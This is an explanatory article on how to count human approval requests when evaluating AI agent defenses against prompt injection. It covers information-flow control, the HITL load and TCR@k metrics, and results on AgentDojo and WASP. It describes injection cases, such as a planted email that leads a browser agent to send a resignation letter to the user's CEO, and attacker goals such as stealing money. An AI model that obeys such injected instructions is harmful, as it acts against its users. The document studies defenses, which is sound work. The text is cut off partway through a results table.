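# Counting human approval requests as a cost when evaluating AI agent safety defenses

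## How agents ask for approval and how defenses are scored

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions, such as sending an email, editing a file, paying a bill or running a command on its user's computer. Many agents stop before a step like this and ask a person to allow or refuse it. These approval requests are among the most common safety measures in commercial agents. They take people's time and attention, which the standard tests of agent safety don't count.

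### From tool call to approval request

A language model acts through tools, which are functions such as reading an inbox or sending a message. The developer gives the model a list of tools with a description of each. The model can then answer in ordinary text or output a tool call, which contains the name of a tool and the arguments to use, such as a recipient and a message body. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that follows. Software around the model passes it the conversation so far. If the model outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, until the model writes a final answer for the user.

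A tool call is therefore only a proposal, and the surrounding software can check it before anything happens. The checks matter most for consequential actions, which have effects outside the agent's own reasoning, such as sending messages, deleting files, making payments or running code. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in the code editor Visual Studio Code, which runs read-only tools on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls.

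One reason for such checks is that strangers can write text that the agent will read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) demonstrates an attack on the agent in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. The attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the planted email while working, treats its text as an order, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

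An indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in data the agent reads, without the attacker talking to the agent directly. According to *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), agents are vulnerable because language models work on plain text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

A defense that inspects a proposed action can allow it, block it or ask a person. Some defenses use only the first two options. *CaMeLoT* (2026) summarizes one such framework, CaMeL, in which a policy returns either "allow" or "deny" for each tool call. Blocking can stop legitimate work. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a defense that shut the agent down whenever a classifier detected an injection, and it raised so many false alarms that the agent finished far fewer tasks. Asking a person avoids that loss if the person is available and judges well.

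Agents also ask clarifying questions, which seek missing information about the task. An agent told to "fix this bug", for example, may need to ask which bug the user means. An approval request instead seeks permission for one concrete action that the agent is ready to take. The benefit of a clarifying question can outweigh the interruption. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites experiments in which clarifying questions raised task success, the share of assigned tasks that the agent completes, by up to 74% over agents that had no chance to ask. An evaluation that counted clarifying questions together with approval requests would penalize an agent for finding out what its user wants.

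### Deterministic and probabilistic defenses

A probabilistic defense makes a bad action less likely but does not guarantee preventing it. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of probabilistic defense. Some developers change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after every tool result or by putting special markers around outside text. Others train the model to follow the user and ignore instructions in data, or use a second model to screen incoming text for injections.

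Kolluri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attacks got past a combination of two training-based defenses 100% of the time, and past twelve other probabilistic defenses about as easily. OpenAI considers prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

A deterministic defense enforces fixed rules in code, so a forbidden action can't run without approval, however persuasive the injected text is. This guarantee depends on somebody having written the right rules. It doesn't cover harmful actions that break no rule, which a model can propose if it misunderstands its user. The guarantee also ends once a rule sends an action to a person, because the person may approve an attack.

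In practice, companies mix the two. Microsoft (2025) combines hardened system prompts and injection detectors with deterministic blocking of known methods for stealing data. It also asks users for consent at some steps. In its guidance for developers, Microsoft describes checking risky actions with the user as the last line of defense.

### How one email can lead to many requests

Much of the work on counting approval requests builds on a deterministic technique called information-flow control, which dates back to 1970s computer security research. The software labels every piece of data, carries the labels forward as the agent works, and checks them before each action.

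In the simplest version, a label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). The user's own request is trusted. An email from outside is untrusted because an attacker could have written it. Anything derived from both kinds of data is also untrusted, which is written in the literature as T ⊔ U = U. The operator ⊔, called "join", returns the more restrictive of two labels.

The same rule covers the model's own output. Costa and colleagues assume that nobody can trace exactly which parts of a conversation led the model to a particular tool call, so the call inherits the combined label of everything the model had in front of it. Their policy for consequential actions is then short. If ℓ_f is the label on the decision to call a tool and ℓ_1 to ℓ_n are the labels on its arguments, the call may run only if

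ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ_1 ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ_n = T

One untrusted input is enough to fail the check. In the out-of-office example, the conversation at first contains only the user's request, so the agent can act freely. When the agent opens the inbox, text from an outside email enters the conversation and makes all of it untrusted. The resignation letter then can't go out without approval, but the policy also requires approval for every other consequential action the agent proposes during the rest of the task, including those the user wants.

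Kolluri and colleagues describe a case where approval requests add up. A user wants the agent to complete all ten items on a to-do list in a harmless email. Each item requires a consequential action, so once the agent has read the email, it needs ten separate approvals. Labels record where text came from, not whether it is malicious, so a safe inbox can produce as many requests as a dangerous one.

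A second kind of label tracks secrecy, often as a list of people who may read the data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data even in an untrusted conversation, as long as every recipient is already allowed to read it.

Labels still compare well with asking before every consequential action, because an agent with labels can act freely until it reads something untrusted. More elaborate systems hold the number of requests down by keeping untrusted text out of the main conversation.

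### How AgentDojo and WASP score a defense

Researchers compare defenses on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with automatic scoring. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the most widely used benchmark for indirect prompt injection, according to Li and colleagues. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Its user tasks are instructions such as paying the bill in a certain file, and its injection tasks are attackers' goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in an email or on a web page.

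The original release has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Each user task is paired with every injection task from the same setting, which gives 40 × 6 cases for the workspace, 21 × 5 for Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking, or 629 in total. By mid-2026 there were more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

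After each run, a piece of code compares the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account with its earlier state and checks whether the right thing happened. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because a successful injection might fool the judge too. They report three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. "Utility" is the usual word for task success in benchmark papers.
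- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which the agent still solves the user's task, without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for agents that operate websites. It uses working copies of the software platform GitLab and the forum Reddit. The attacker can write posts, issues and comments like any site user, but has no other control over the pages. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the user's project and changing the user's email address. The benchmark combines each goal with two ordinary tasks, such as commenting on a post, and two styles of injection, which makes 84 cases.

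Evtimov and colleagues measure attack success in two ways. The intermediate rate counts every case in which the agent starts to follow the attacker, as judged by a language model. The end-to-end rate counts only cases in which the attacker's goal is complete at the end, as checked by fixed rules. OpenAI's o1 model, in its more vulnerable configuration, had an intermediate rate of 85.7% but an end-to-end rate of 16.7%. Evtimov and colleagues attribute this gap largely to the limited skill of the agents, which often got off track before finishing the attacker's task. Those were models of early 2025, and a more capable agent would be better able to finish the attack. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

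Neither benchmark's standard scores include human effort. No person takes part in the runs, so anyone testing a defense that relies on approval has to decide how its requests are answered. Refusing every request makes the task fail, while granting every request leaves the person's work uncounted. Kolluri and colleagues object that earlier studies tested deterministic defenses with no approvals available but compared them with undefended agents that, in effect, had unlimited approvals. On that comparison, deterministic defenses lose up to 30% of task completion on AgentDojo. Kolluri and colleagues propose two additional measures, HITL ("human in the loop") load, which totals the approval requests on completed tasks, and TCR@k, the share of tasks completed with at most k requests each.

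Evtimov and colleagues had good reason to report task success alongside attack success. An agent that stops as soon as it gets an instruction completes no tasks, but it would rank first if only attack success were measured. The two scores still don't measure how often an agent asks for approval. An agent that asks before every click could do well on both if the person answering never got tired or made a mistake.

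Newer work still mostly scores defenses by attack success and task success. *StepGuard* (2026) places a guard model in front of each tool call and measures both on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues use the same two measures in AgentDyn, which they built because they found existing benchmarks too easy. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. Short tasks also leave little room for approval requests to pile up. An average AgentDojo task takes about 3.5 steps, compared with about 7 for AgentDyn, so request counts from AgentDojo may well understate what people face in longer work.

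### How much commercial agents rely on people

Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 academic papers, 21 production agent systems and 26 security plugins, with data up to April 2026. They sorted the ways people take part in security decisions into five groups.

| Mechanism | What happens | Papers | Production systems (of 21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope configuration | The user or an administrator limits which tools, files or networks the agent can reach | 4 | 16 |
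| Runtime approval | A person allows or refuses actions while the agent works | 5 | 15 |
| Policy specification | Somebody writes rules for the agent's behavior | 13 | 14 |
| Trust labeling | Somebody marks data or tools as trusted or untrusted | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring | Software checks actions against the user's request or past behavior | 5 | 0 |

Approval requests are in 15 of the 21 products, but none has trust labels, which could be used to identify unnecessary requests. Instead, some products ask before every action in their default mode, and some ask only when an action matches a list of dangerous patterns or would leave a sandbox, a sealed-off area in which the agent can do little damage. Requests also vary in how much the user has to review. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks about individual shell commands by default, while the programming agent Devin asks its user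 to review a whole plan and later the finished code. Approving a plan and approving a command each count as one request, even though they take different amounts of work.

The survey establishes that people are a working part of most of these systems, so a benchmark that leaves them out tests something different from what customers use. Wang and colleagues also read the numbers as a natural experiment in favor of human participation, since many companies arrived at it independently. That reading is too strong. A company may ship approval requests because they are cheap to build, and adoption figures don't measure how often the requests appear or how many attacks they stop. The survey also relies on public documentation, so it could have missed labels that a product uses internally.

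If two defenses stop the same attacks and finish the same tasks, they would get the same scores on AgentDojo and WASP, even if one sends its user ten times as many approval requests. Their scores should differ, but the size of the difference still has to be decided.

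## Formulas for counting approval requests

The obvious first measure is the number of approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues run an agent on a benchmark, log its tool calls, and afterwards count the calls that would have needed a person's approval. This count takes little extra work to add once the data and tools have labels and policies.

### HITL load and TCR@k

Take a set of n tasks, t_1 to t_n. When the agent attempts task t_i, it produces a trace τ_i, the ordered list of its tool calls. Let S_i be the set of all traces that complete the task. On AgentDojo, the benchmark's checking code decides whether a trace belongs to S_i. Let v(τ) be the number of tool calls in trace τ whose labels fail the policy check. Each failed check costs one approval request. Kolluri and colleagues then define

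HITL load = Σ v(τ_i), added up over every i for which τ_i ∈ S_i

TCR@k = (1/n) × |{ i : τ_i ∈ S_i and v(τ_i) ≤ k }|

Here Σ means a sum, ∈ means "belongs to", and vertical bars give the number of members in a set. HITL load is a total over completed tasks only. TCR@k is the number of tasks the agent completes with at most k requests, divided by all n tasks, including failed ones. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent completes with no requests, and TCR@∞, which sets no limit on requests, is the ordinary task success rate.

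An agent without labels has no policy check to pass, so Kolluri and colleagues count one request for every consequential action it takes. The total depends on how many actions the tools split a task into. On WASP, they treat clicking, typing and going to a page as consequential, but not hovering or scrolling. An agent that must ask before each click can need several approvals to post one comment.

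The two measures are closely related. A completed task that took three requests is missing from TCR@0, TCR@1 and TCR@2, and it adds three to the load. Adding up the gaps over all budgets therefore gives back the load:

HITL load = n × [(TCR@∞ − TCR@0) + (TCR@∞ − TCR@1) + (TCR@∞ − TCR@2) + …]

The published AgentDojo results fit this formula. For one agent without labels, the gaps add up to 49.8 percentage points. Over 97 tasks, that is 48.3 requests, close to the load of 48.2 that Kolluri and colleagues report. A reader can calculate the load from the full TCR@k curve, but can't tell from the load alone whether the requests were spread out or fell on a few tasks.

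### Why the count covers successful runs without attacks

Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed tasks because they can't assume that a person would have kept approving. In most of their failed runs, the agent repeatedly proposed actions that failed the check and made no progress, and the experiment let it continue. A real user would probably have noticed, refused and stopped the agent. Counting those requests would mostly measure how long a stuck agent was allowed to run.

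However, leaving failed tasks out of the load misses some of the requests that users answer. A user who gives up after the fourth pointless request has still answered four requests without getting the task done, and none of the four is included in the load. A separate count for failed tasks, with a stated rule for when the user gives up, would capture these requests.

The definition also requires runs without attacks. If nobody has tampered with the data and the agent is on track to finish the task, approval is usually the right answer, so the experimenters can assume it without modeling a person's decisions. An injected action should be refused. Ordinary use is also mostly free of attacks, so most interruptions will happen when there is no attack.

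Published loads don't always follow the definition. On WASP, Kolluri and colleagues report an average instead of a total, and every WASP case contains an injection. A "HITL load" of 3 from WASP therefore isn't directly comparable with one of 48 from AgentDojo, because the first is an average over attacked cases and the second is a total over attack-free ones.

The assumption that the person approves is the most important of the three choices. For attacks on AgentDojo, Kolluri and colleagues assume the opposite: that a person would review and stop any consequential action that came from an injection. Together, these assumptions describe a reviewer who approves everything the user wants and refuses everything an attacker wants. That's acceptable for counting interruptions, but it doesn't show how safe an agent is when the person reviewing its requests is tired or in a hurry.

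### A worked example

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks:

| Task | Completed? | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 4 | Yes | 3 |
| 5 | No | 6 |

The load is 0 + 0 + 1 + 3 = 4, since the six requests on the failed task don't count. Two of the five tasks needed no request, so TCR@0 is 40%. With one request allowed per task, the agent also completes task 3, so TCR@1 is 60%, and TCR@2 is the same. With three allowed, it also completes task 4, so TCR@3 is 80%. Allowing more requests doesn't raise the rate further.

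If the agent also fails task 4 after the same three requests, the load drops from 4 to 1, but only because the agent completed fewer tasks. The user still answers ten requests and now gets three finished tasks instead of four.

Dividing by the number of completed tasks doesn't fix this problem. In the example, the average falls from 4/4 = 1 request per completed task to 1/3, which looks even better, because the task that dropped out had the most requests. Hard tasks are likely to need more approvals, so a weak agent can appear to need few approvals because it fails those tasks. TCR@k doesn't have this flaw, since failing a task cannot raise it at any budget. In the example, TCR@3 falls from 80% to 60%. HITL load can therefore be interpreted only alongside task success, or on the subset of tasks that both agents complete.

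An agent that never asks for approval has a load of 0, and its TCR@0 equals its full success rate. This is the lowest possible load, but the agent may still take harmful actions, such as sending resignation letters to CEOs. Comparing loads therefore also requires agents with about the same security. Kolluri and colleagues try to achieve this on AgentDojo by giving every agent an approval step, including the one without labels.

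### Requests per task, per action and per hour

Many evaluations divide the number of requests by another quantity so that runs of different sizes can be compared. Each denominator loses different information. Suppose the original five tasks took two hours in total and involved 50 proposed actions, all harmless. The person received ten requests, including those from the failed task.

| Measure | In the example | What it hides |
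|---|---|---|
| Requests per task | 10 / 5 = 2 | Two tasks had no requests and one had six |
| Share of tasks with any request | 3 / 5 = 60% | Whether a task took one request or six |
| Escalation rate (share of proposed actions sent to a person) | 10 / 50 = 20% | How many actions the agent takes |
| Actions between requests | 50 / 10 = 5 | Whether requests come evenly or in bursts |
| Time between requests | 120 / 10 = 12 minutes | How fast the agent works |
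| False positive rate of the gate (share of harmless actions it stops) | 10 / 50 = 20% | Justified requests, and dangerous actions that got through |

An average per task is easy to understand but sensitive to a few bad cases. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a case study of agents doing software work on two codebases, counts every time a person had to steer, correct or guide the work, which is broader than counting approval requests. The mean was 2.9 interventions per work item and the median was 2, so some items needed far more help than the typical one.

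In the same study, the size of the gap between two projects depends on the denominator. A pricing platform averaged 3 interventions per item and a deal negotiation platform averaged 2.6. Items on the pricing platform also took fewer cycles, 6.7 on average against 9.4. Dividing the averages gives about 0.45 interventions per cycle for pricing and 0.28 for negotiation, a wider gap. The per-item figures are more useful for deciding which project needs more staff, and the per-cycle figures for studying how independently the agent works.

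Escalation rate has the opposite weakness, since it doesn't measure volume. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical guards for the same coding agent, one that escalates five actions a day and one that escalates five hundred. If the first monitors 500 actions a day and the second 50,000, both have an escalation rate of 1%, but the second gives its human reviewer 100 times as many requests to answer.

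The same result can also be reported as a count or a share. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a guard model checks a research agent's work at several stages and calls in a person when its confidence is low. Each agent model needed 45 to 94 interventions on 828 test examples, which the paper also reports as 5.4% to 11.4% of the data. The percentage sounds smaller, and it may not equal the share of examples that needed a person, because one example passes through several checks and could trigger more than one intervention. GPT-4o led to fewer interventions than o4-mini, which the paper says could reflect either better judgment or overconfidence.

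Kolluri and colleagues describe autonomy in two ways. Their abstract describes it as the fraction of consequential actions that an agent can execute without human approval, which would be one minus an escalation rate. Their formulas instead define HITL load, which is a total with no denominator, and TCR@k, which is a fraction of tasks. The formulas are a better guide to the burden on the user. Suppose one agent completes a job with 40 consequential actions, another completes it with 8, and each asks for approval four times. By the abstract's fraction, the first agent is 90% autonomous and the second 50%, although the user answered four requests either way. An agent could also raise its fraction by splitting its work into more small steps that pass the check.

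Security metrics have the same problem with denominators. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, defines an Unsafe Action Rate per test scenario and a Policy Adherence Rate per executed action. If every scenario contains 50 actions and one violation, the first rate is 100% and the second is 98%. The survey lists human approval as a defense, but none of its metrics measures how often a person has to give it.

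### Sessions and time between interruptions

Product companies often report interventions per session because their logs record sessions. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the average among its own staff using Claude Code fell from 5.4 to 3.3 interventions per session between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Together, the two figures are good evidence of progress, but the drop in interventions wouldn't be enough by itself, because it could result from shorter sessions.

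*Wink* (2026), which describes a system that helps coding agents recover from their own mistakes, illustrates the risk. In a live trial, engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session. The agents' running time per session also fell by 4.3%, though that change was not statistically significant. If the drop in running time was real, interventions per minute of agent work hardly changed. Engineers still benefited if they got the same work done in each session, but a per-session count doesn't measure that.

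Time between interruptions seems closer to what a user experiences, but it varies so widely that an agent's measured independence can depend on the statistic used. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's study, the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed fairly stable from October 2025 to January 2026. Over the same months, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45.

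The longest turns got somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base may have changed the mix of sessions, and that people returning from the holidays may have brought more narrowly defined work. Neither explanation involves how often the software requests approval. A turn can also end because the agent has finished, and a faster model shortens the time between requests without increasing their number.

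### False alarms and missed requests

A false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops. It is useful for tuning a gate, but a low rate can still mean many interruptions if the agent takes many actions. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites a rate of 0.4% on real traffic for auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a model reviews actions in place of the user. At that rate, the gate would stop 40 of every 10,000 harmless actions.

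*Parallax* (2026) also contains a figure of 0.4%, but it measures something different. Parallax passes proposed actions through a series of checks, with a person as the last resort. In a test with 280 attacks, one (0.4%) reached the person. Because every case was an attack, the figure doesn't show how often the system would interrupt ordinary work. A gate with the same result could still require approval for about half of all harmless file edits.

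Neither figure covers requests that should have happened and didn't. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes two measures that address both unnecessary and missed requests. Escalation precision is the share of escalations in which the person changed the outcome or confirmed that approval was required. Escalation recall is the share of cases needing escalation in which the system escalated before acting. An agent that never asks has the lowest possible HITL load but an escalation recall of zero, so reporting both would reveal the missed requests. Measuring recall is difficult because someone has to decide which cases needed a person. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers who labeled 125 agent actions by risk agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

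### Published definitions of human intervention rate

The name "human intervention rate" covers several different quantities. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey by Xu, describes it as how often a supervisor must step in, through "manual approval, correction, rollback". With N tasks and T_i steps in task i, the survey gives two formulas:

Intervention rate = (1/N) × Σ h_i

Interventions per step = Σ H_i / Σ T_i

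It doesn't define h_i or H_i. A natural reading is that h_i is 1 if anybody intervened in task i and 0 otherwise, while H_i is the number of interventions. In the five-task example, that makes the intervention rate 60%. If h_i is a count instead, the rate is 2. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) repeats both formulas and lists them as safety metrics.

Xu's definition counts approvals and rollbacks equally, which is a bigger problem than its symbols. An agent that asked permission five times before acting gets the same score as one that made five mistakes its user had to undo. A safety metric ought to distinguish these agents, because a rollback comes after something has gone wrong.

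*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for the share of all steps in an interaction that a human takes. The benchmark has 397 tasks, and a language model plays the human. The human's steps include answering clarifying questions and commenting on drafts, so the rate depends heavily on the type of work. For GPT-4.1, it was 19.9% on research tasks and 51.5% on bargaining, where talking to the other side is the task.

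A low rate on this benchmark isn't necessarily a good sign. Claude Sonnet 4's rate on research tasks was only 10.9%, and it delivered a proposal in 86.7% of them but passed none. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agent settling on its own answer without consulting the human. They also had a model judge rate the agents' questions. In coding tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 0.99 for the quality of its clarifying questions and 0.15 for how justified its authorization requests were. A total of human steps counts the useful questions and the poorly justified requests together.

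Other papers use similar names for still other things:

- *SEA-Eval* (2026) has a "user intervention rate" that counts manual corrections, rollbacks and interruptions started by the user. Approval requests aren't on its list, so an agent could ask constantly without raising it.
- *CORA* (2026), on agents that operate phones, has an "over-intervention rate". The name suggests unnecessary interventions, but the formula counts every step at which the system calls its diagnostic component, whether or not the call was needed.
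- *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) divides human steps by agent steps. One human step for every four agent steps gives 25% by this method and 20% by the one in HAS-Bench.
- *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) recommends reporting interventions per unit of time, but there the agent is the one that intervenes, by stepping in to help its user.

A reported intervention rate is therefore nearly meaningless without its formula. For approval requests, a usable report would give the number of requests and the numbers of tasks, actions and hours over which they were counted, so that readers could compute most of the rates above.

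### Approval rate measures the answers

Approval rate is the share of requests that the person allows. It describes how people answer, not how many requests they get, but it is the easiest of these figures to mistake for a measure of burden. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of permission prompts. A user who refuses 3 of 100 prompts a month has the same 97% rate as one who refuses 300 of 10,000.

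The approval rate can also change when the reviewer's behavior stays the same. Suppose a person gets 100 requests and allows 97. A new rule then removes 90 requests for plainly safe commands, all of which the person would have allowed. The person now reviews only ten requests and decides them as before, allowing seven, so the approval rate drops from 97% to 70%.

A high approval rate may mean that the agent proposes sensible actions or that the reviewer has stopped reading. To tell these apart, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls for evidence on how long reviewers take to approve and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting proposals with serious errors, which the software blocks before they take effect, and recording how many the reviewers catch.

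## How the ranking of defenses changes when requests are counted

Deterministic defenses have a reputation for stopping attacks but letting agents finish fewer tasks. The main examples are CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025. CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, puts untrusted text into variables whose contents the main model can't see. The model can pass a variable to a tool, or have a second model without tools extract a fact from it. If the main model opens the variable itself, everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted. The original evaluations of these two systems reported the losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo that Kolluri and colleagues question.

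Costa and colleagues also found that, with policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer. FIDES evidently does better than a basic agent only when that agent has to pass the same checks.

### Unequal approval budgets

Kolluri and colleagues object that earlier papers compared the TCR@0 of an agent with a defense to the TCR@∞ of an agent without one. With no approvals available, a call that fails the policy check doesn't run, so the task often fails even if the user would have approved the call. Their remedy is to give both agents the same number of approvals.

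Six of the eight people who wrote this criticism also worked on FIDES, so they are partly revising their own evaluation and have a stake in the result. FIDES also moved closer to ordinary use in May 2026, when Microsoft (2026) announced it as an experimental feature of Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers.

### The AgentDojo experiment

Kolluri and colleagues tested four agents on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks:

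- Basic has no labels and asks before every consequential action.
- Basic-IFC is the same agent with information-flow control. It asks only when an action fails the policy check.
- FIDES adds the hidden variables to information-flow control.
- Prudentia, their new design, is a version of FIDES that knows the labels and policies and can plan around them.

Each agent attempted the tasks five times with each of four OpenAI models. The main results use o3-mini and o4-mini, and an appendix adds GPT-4o and GPT-5, with GPT-5 set to high reasoning effort. Newer models have superseded all four. The table shows averages over the five repetitions, and each load is the total for one pass through the benchmark.

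| Model | Agent | Task success (TCR@∞) | HITL load | TCR@0 | TCR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o | Basic-IFC | 72.2% | 39.4 | 38.4% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4o | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% | 58.4% |
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5% | 48.2 | 24.3% | 54.4% |
| o3-mini | Basic-IFC | 62.5% | 32.4 | 35.5% | 58.8% |
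| o3-mini | FIDES | 64.3% | 18.8 | 50.1% | 60.8% |
| o3-mini | Prudentia | 69.8% | 16.4 | 59.1% | 66.1% |
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1% | 48.6 | 32.8% | 62.9% |
| o4-mini | Basic-IFC | 70.1% | 34.6 | 42.5% | 66.0% |
| o4-mini | FIDES | 75.7% | 36.8 | 53.2% | 68.5% |
| o4-mini | Prudentia | 73.2% | 19.2 | 59.4% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 | Basic-IFC | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% | 66.2% |
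| GPT-5 | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5 | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% | 79.5% |

With o3-mini, the ranking of FIDES and Basic reverses once requests are counted. The old comparison gives Basic unlimited approvals and FIDES none, and Basic completes more tasks, 62.5% against 50.1%. With no approvals for either, FIDES completes about twice as many tasks as Basic, 50.1% against 24.3%. With unlimited approvals for both, they complete nearly the same share, but the user answers 18.8 requests with FIDES and 48.2 with Basic.

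Basic and Basic-IFC give the clearest comparison because their task success is identical with every model. With o3-mini, adding labels to Basic cuts the approval load by about a third, from 48.2 to 32.4. All the requests it removes were for actions that the policy check could approve without a human.

Comparing FIDES with Prudentia is harder because they complete different tasks. With o4-mini, FIDES completes 2.5 percentage points more of the tasks, or two to three out of 97, but needs 17.6 more requests. The difference in task success is smaller than either agent's standard deviation (3.0 and 5.2 points), so the difference in requests is the better supported result. With GPT-5, Prudentia completes 72.7% of tasks without any approval requests, slightly more than Basic completes with unlimited approvals. No other deterministic agent in the experiment does this with any of the models.

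### The first approval matters most

Much of FIDES's advantage over Basic disappears if the user will answer one request per task. With o3-mini, FIDES leads by 25.8 percentage points when neither agent may ask, by 6.4 points with one request allowed and by 3.3 points with two. Basic's load of 48.2 requests is spread over about 61 completed tasks, so even the agent that always asks averages less than one request per completed task.

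With GPT-4o, allowing a single approval nearly reverses the ranking. At TCR@0, FIDES comes first, followed by Prudentia, Basic-IFC and Basic. At TCR@1, the order is Basic-IFC, Basic, Prudentia, FIDES. FIDES has by far the lowest load of the four, at 7.8, but it also fails many tasks that Basic completes. Kolluri and colleagues focus on reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because these models cope better with the hidden variables. That is a fair reason to recommend a reasoning model to anyone who uses FIDES or Prudentia, but it also means that the benefit of the defense depends on the model.

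Several percentages in the main text of the paper hold for only some of the models:

- The text puts the TCR@0 of Basic-IFC 9.7% above that of Basic, and the TCR@0 of FIDES 10.7% above that of Basic-IFC. Both are percentage points for o4-mini, although the paragraph before them is mostly about o3-mini, where the differences are 11.2 and 14.6 points.
- A summary line credits Basic-IFC and FIDES with cutting requests by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6 compared with Basic. This range comes from o3-mini. With o4-mini, the factors are about 1.4 for Basic-IFC and 1.3 for FIDES.
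- Prudentia's reduction of "up to 1.9×" compared with FIDES leaves out GPT-5, where the load falls from 41.3 to 7.3, a factor of almost 6. With GPT-4o the load goes the other way and triples.
- Prudentia doesn't lead at every approval budget, as the text has it. With o4-mini, FIDES overtakes it once the user accepts three requests per task, at 73.6% against 72.4%, though this gap is well within the variation between repetitions.

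None of this undermines the finding that labels save requests. The size of the saving is much less stable than the headline factors suggest.

### How much of the loss comes from the mismatch

The same table makes it possible to split the old-style loss into two parts. One is the work that FIDES fails to complete even with unlimited approvals. The other is the work it could complete with approvals but not without them:

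Basic TCR@∞ − FIDES TCR@0 = (Basic TCR@∞ − FIDES TCR@∞) + (FIDES TCR@∞ − FIDES TCR@0)

| Model | Apparent loss (points) | Remains with unlimited approvals | Due to withheld approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.9 | 15.9 | 6.0 |
| o3-mini | 12.4 | −1.8 | 14.2 |
| o4-mini | 16.9 | −5.6 | 22.5 |
| GPT-5 | 15.2 | −6.6 | 21.8 |

A negative number means that FIDES completes more tasks than Basic. The mismatch accounts for more than the whole apparent loss with the three reasoning models, but only just over a quarter of it with GPT-4o. The rest of the GPT-4o loss is a real drop in the agent's ability to complete tasks. Kolluri and colleagues are right about the comparison, but some deterministic defenses still reduce task completion after it is corrected.

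CaMeL's program can't change in response to what the agent reads, and a user can't add a missing step by approving an action. Li and colleagues saw severe drops in task success with CaMeL on AgentDyn, where every task requires the agent to adapt its plan. Few AgentDojo tasks require this, so results on that benchmark probably understate the loss in task success.

More recent measurements of CaMeL on AgentDojo vary widely. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that CaMeL lowered success on the benchmark's ordinary tasks from 86.6% to 64.9% with Anthropic's Sonnet 5, but only from 77.3% to 73.2% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. They treat each decision by a defense as either "allow" or "deny", with no option to ask a person. Their figures, like those from the earlier evaluations, therefore mix failures of the fixed program with refusals that a user could have overruled.

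### Results on WASP

Kolluri and colleagues also compared Basic and Prudentia on 48 GitLab cases and 36 Reddit cases from WASP. They measured attack success with WASP's intermediate rate, which includes attacks that never reach the attacker's goal. Prudentia's attack success rate and load were both 0 in every row, so the table omits those columns.

| Model | Site | Attack success, Basic | Average load, Basic | Task success, Basic | Task success, Prudentia |
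|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GitLab | 20.8% | 2.87 | 64.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | Reddit | 47.2% | 1.56 | 36.1% | 55.6% |
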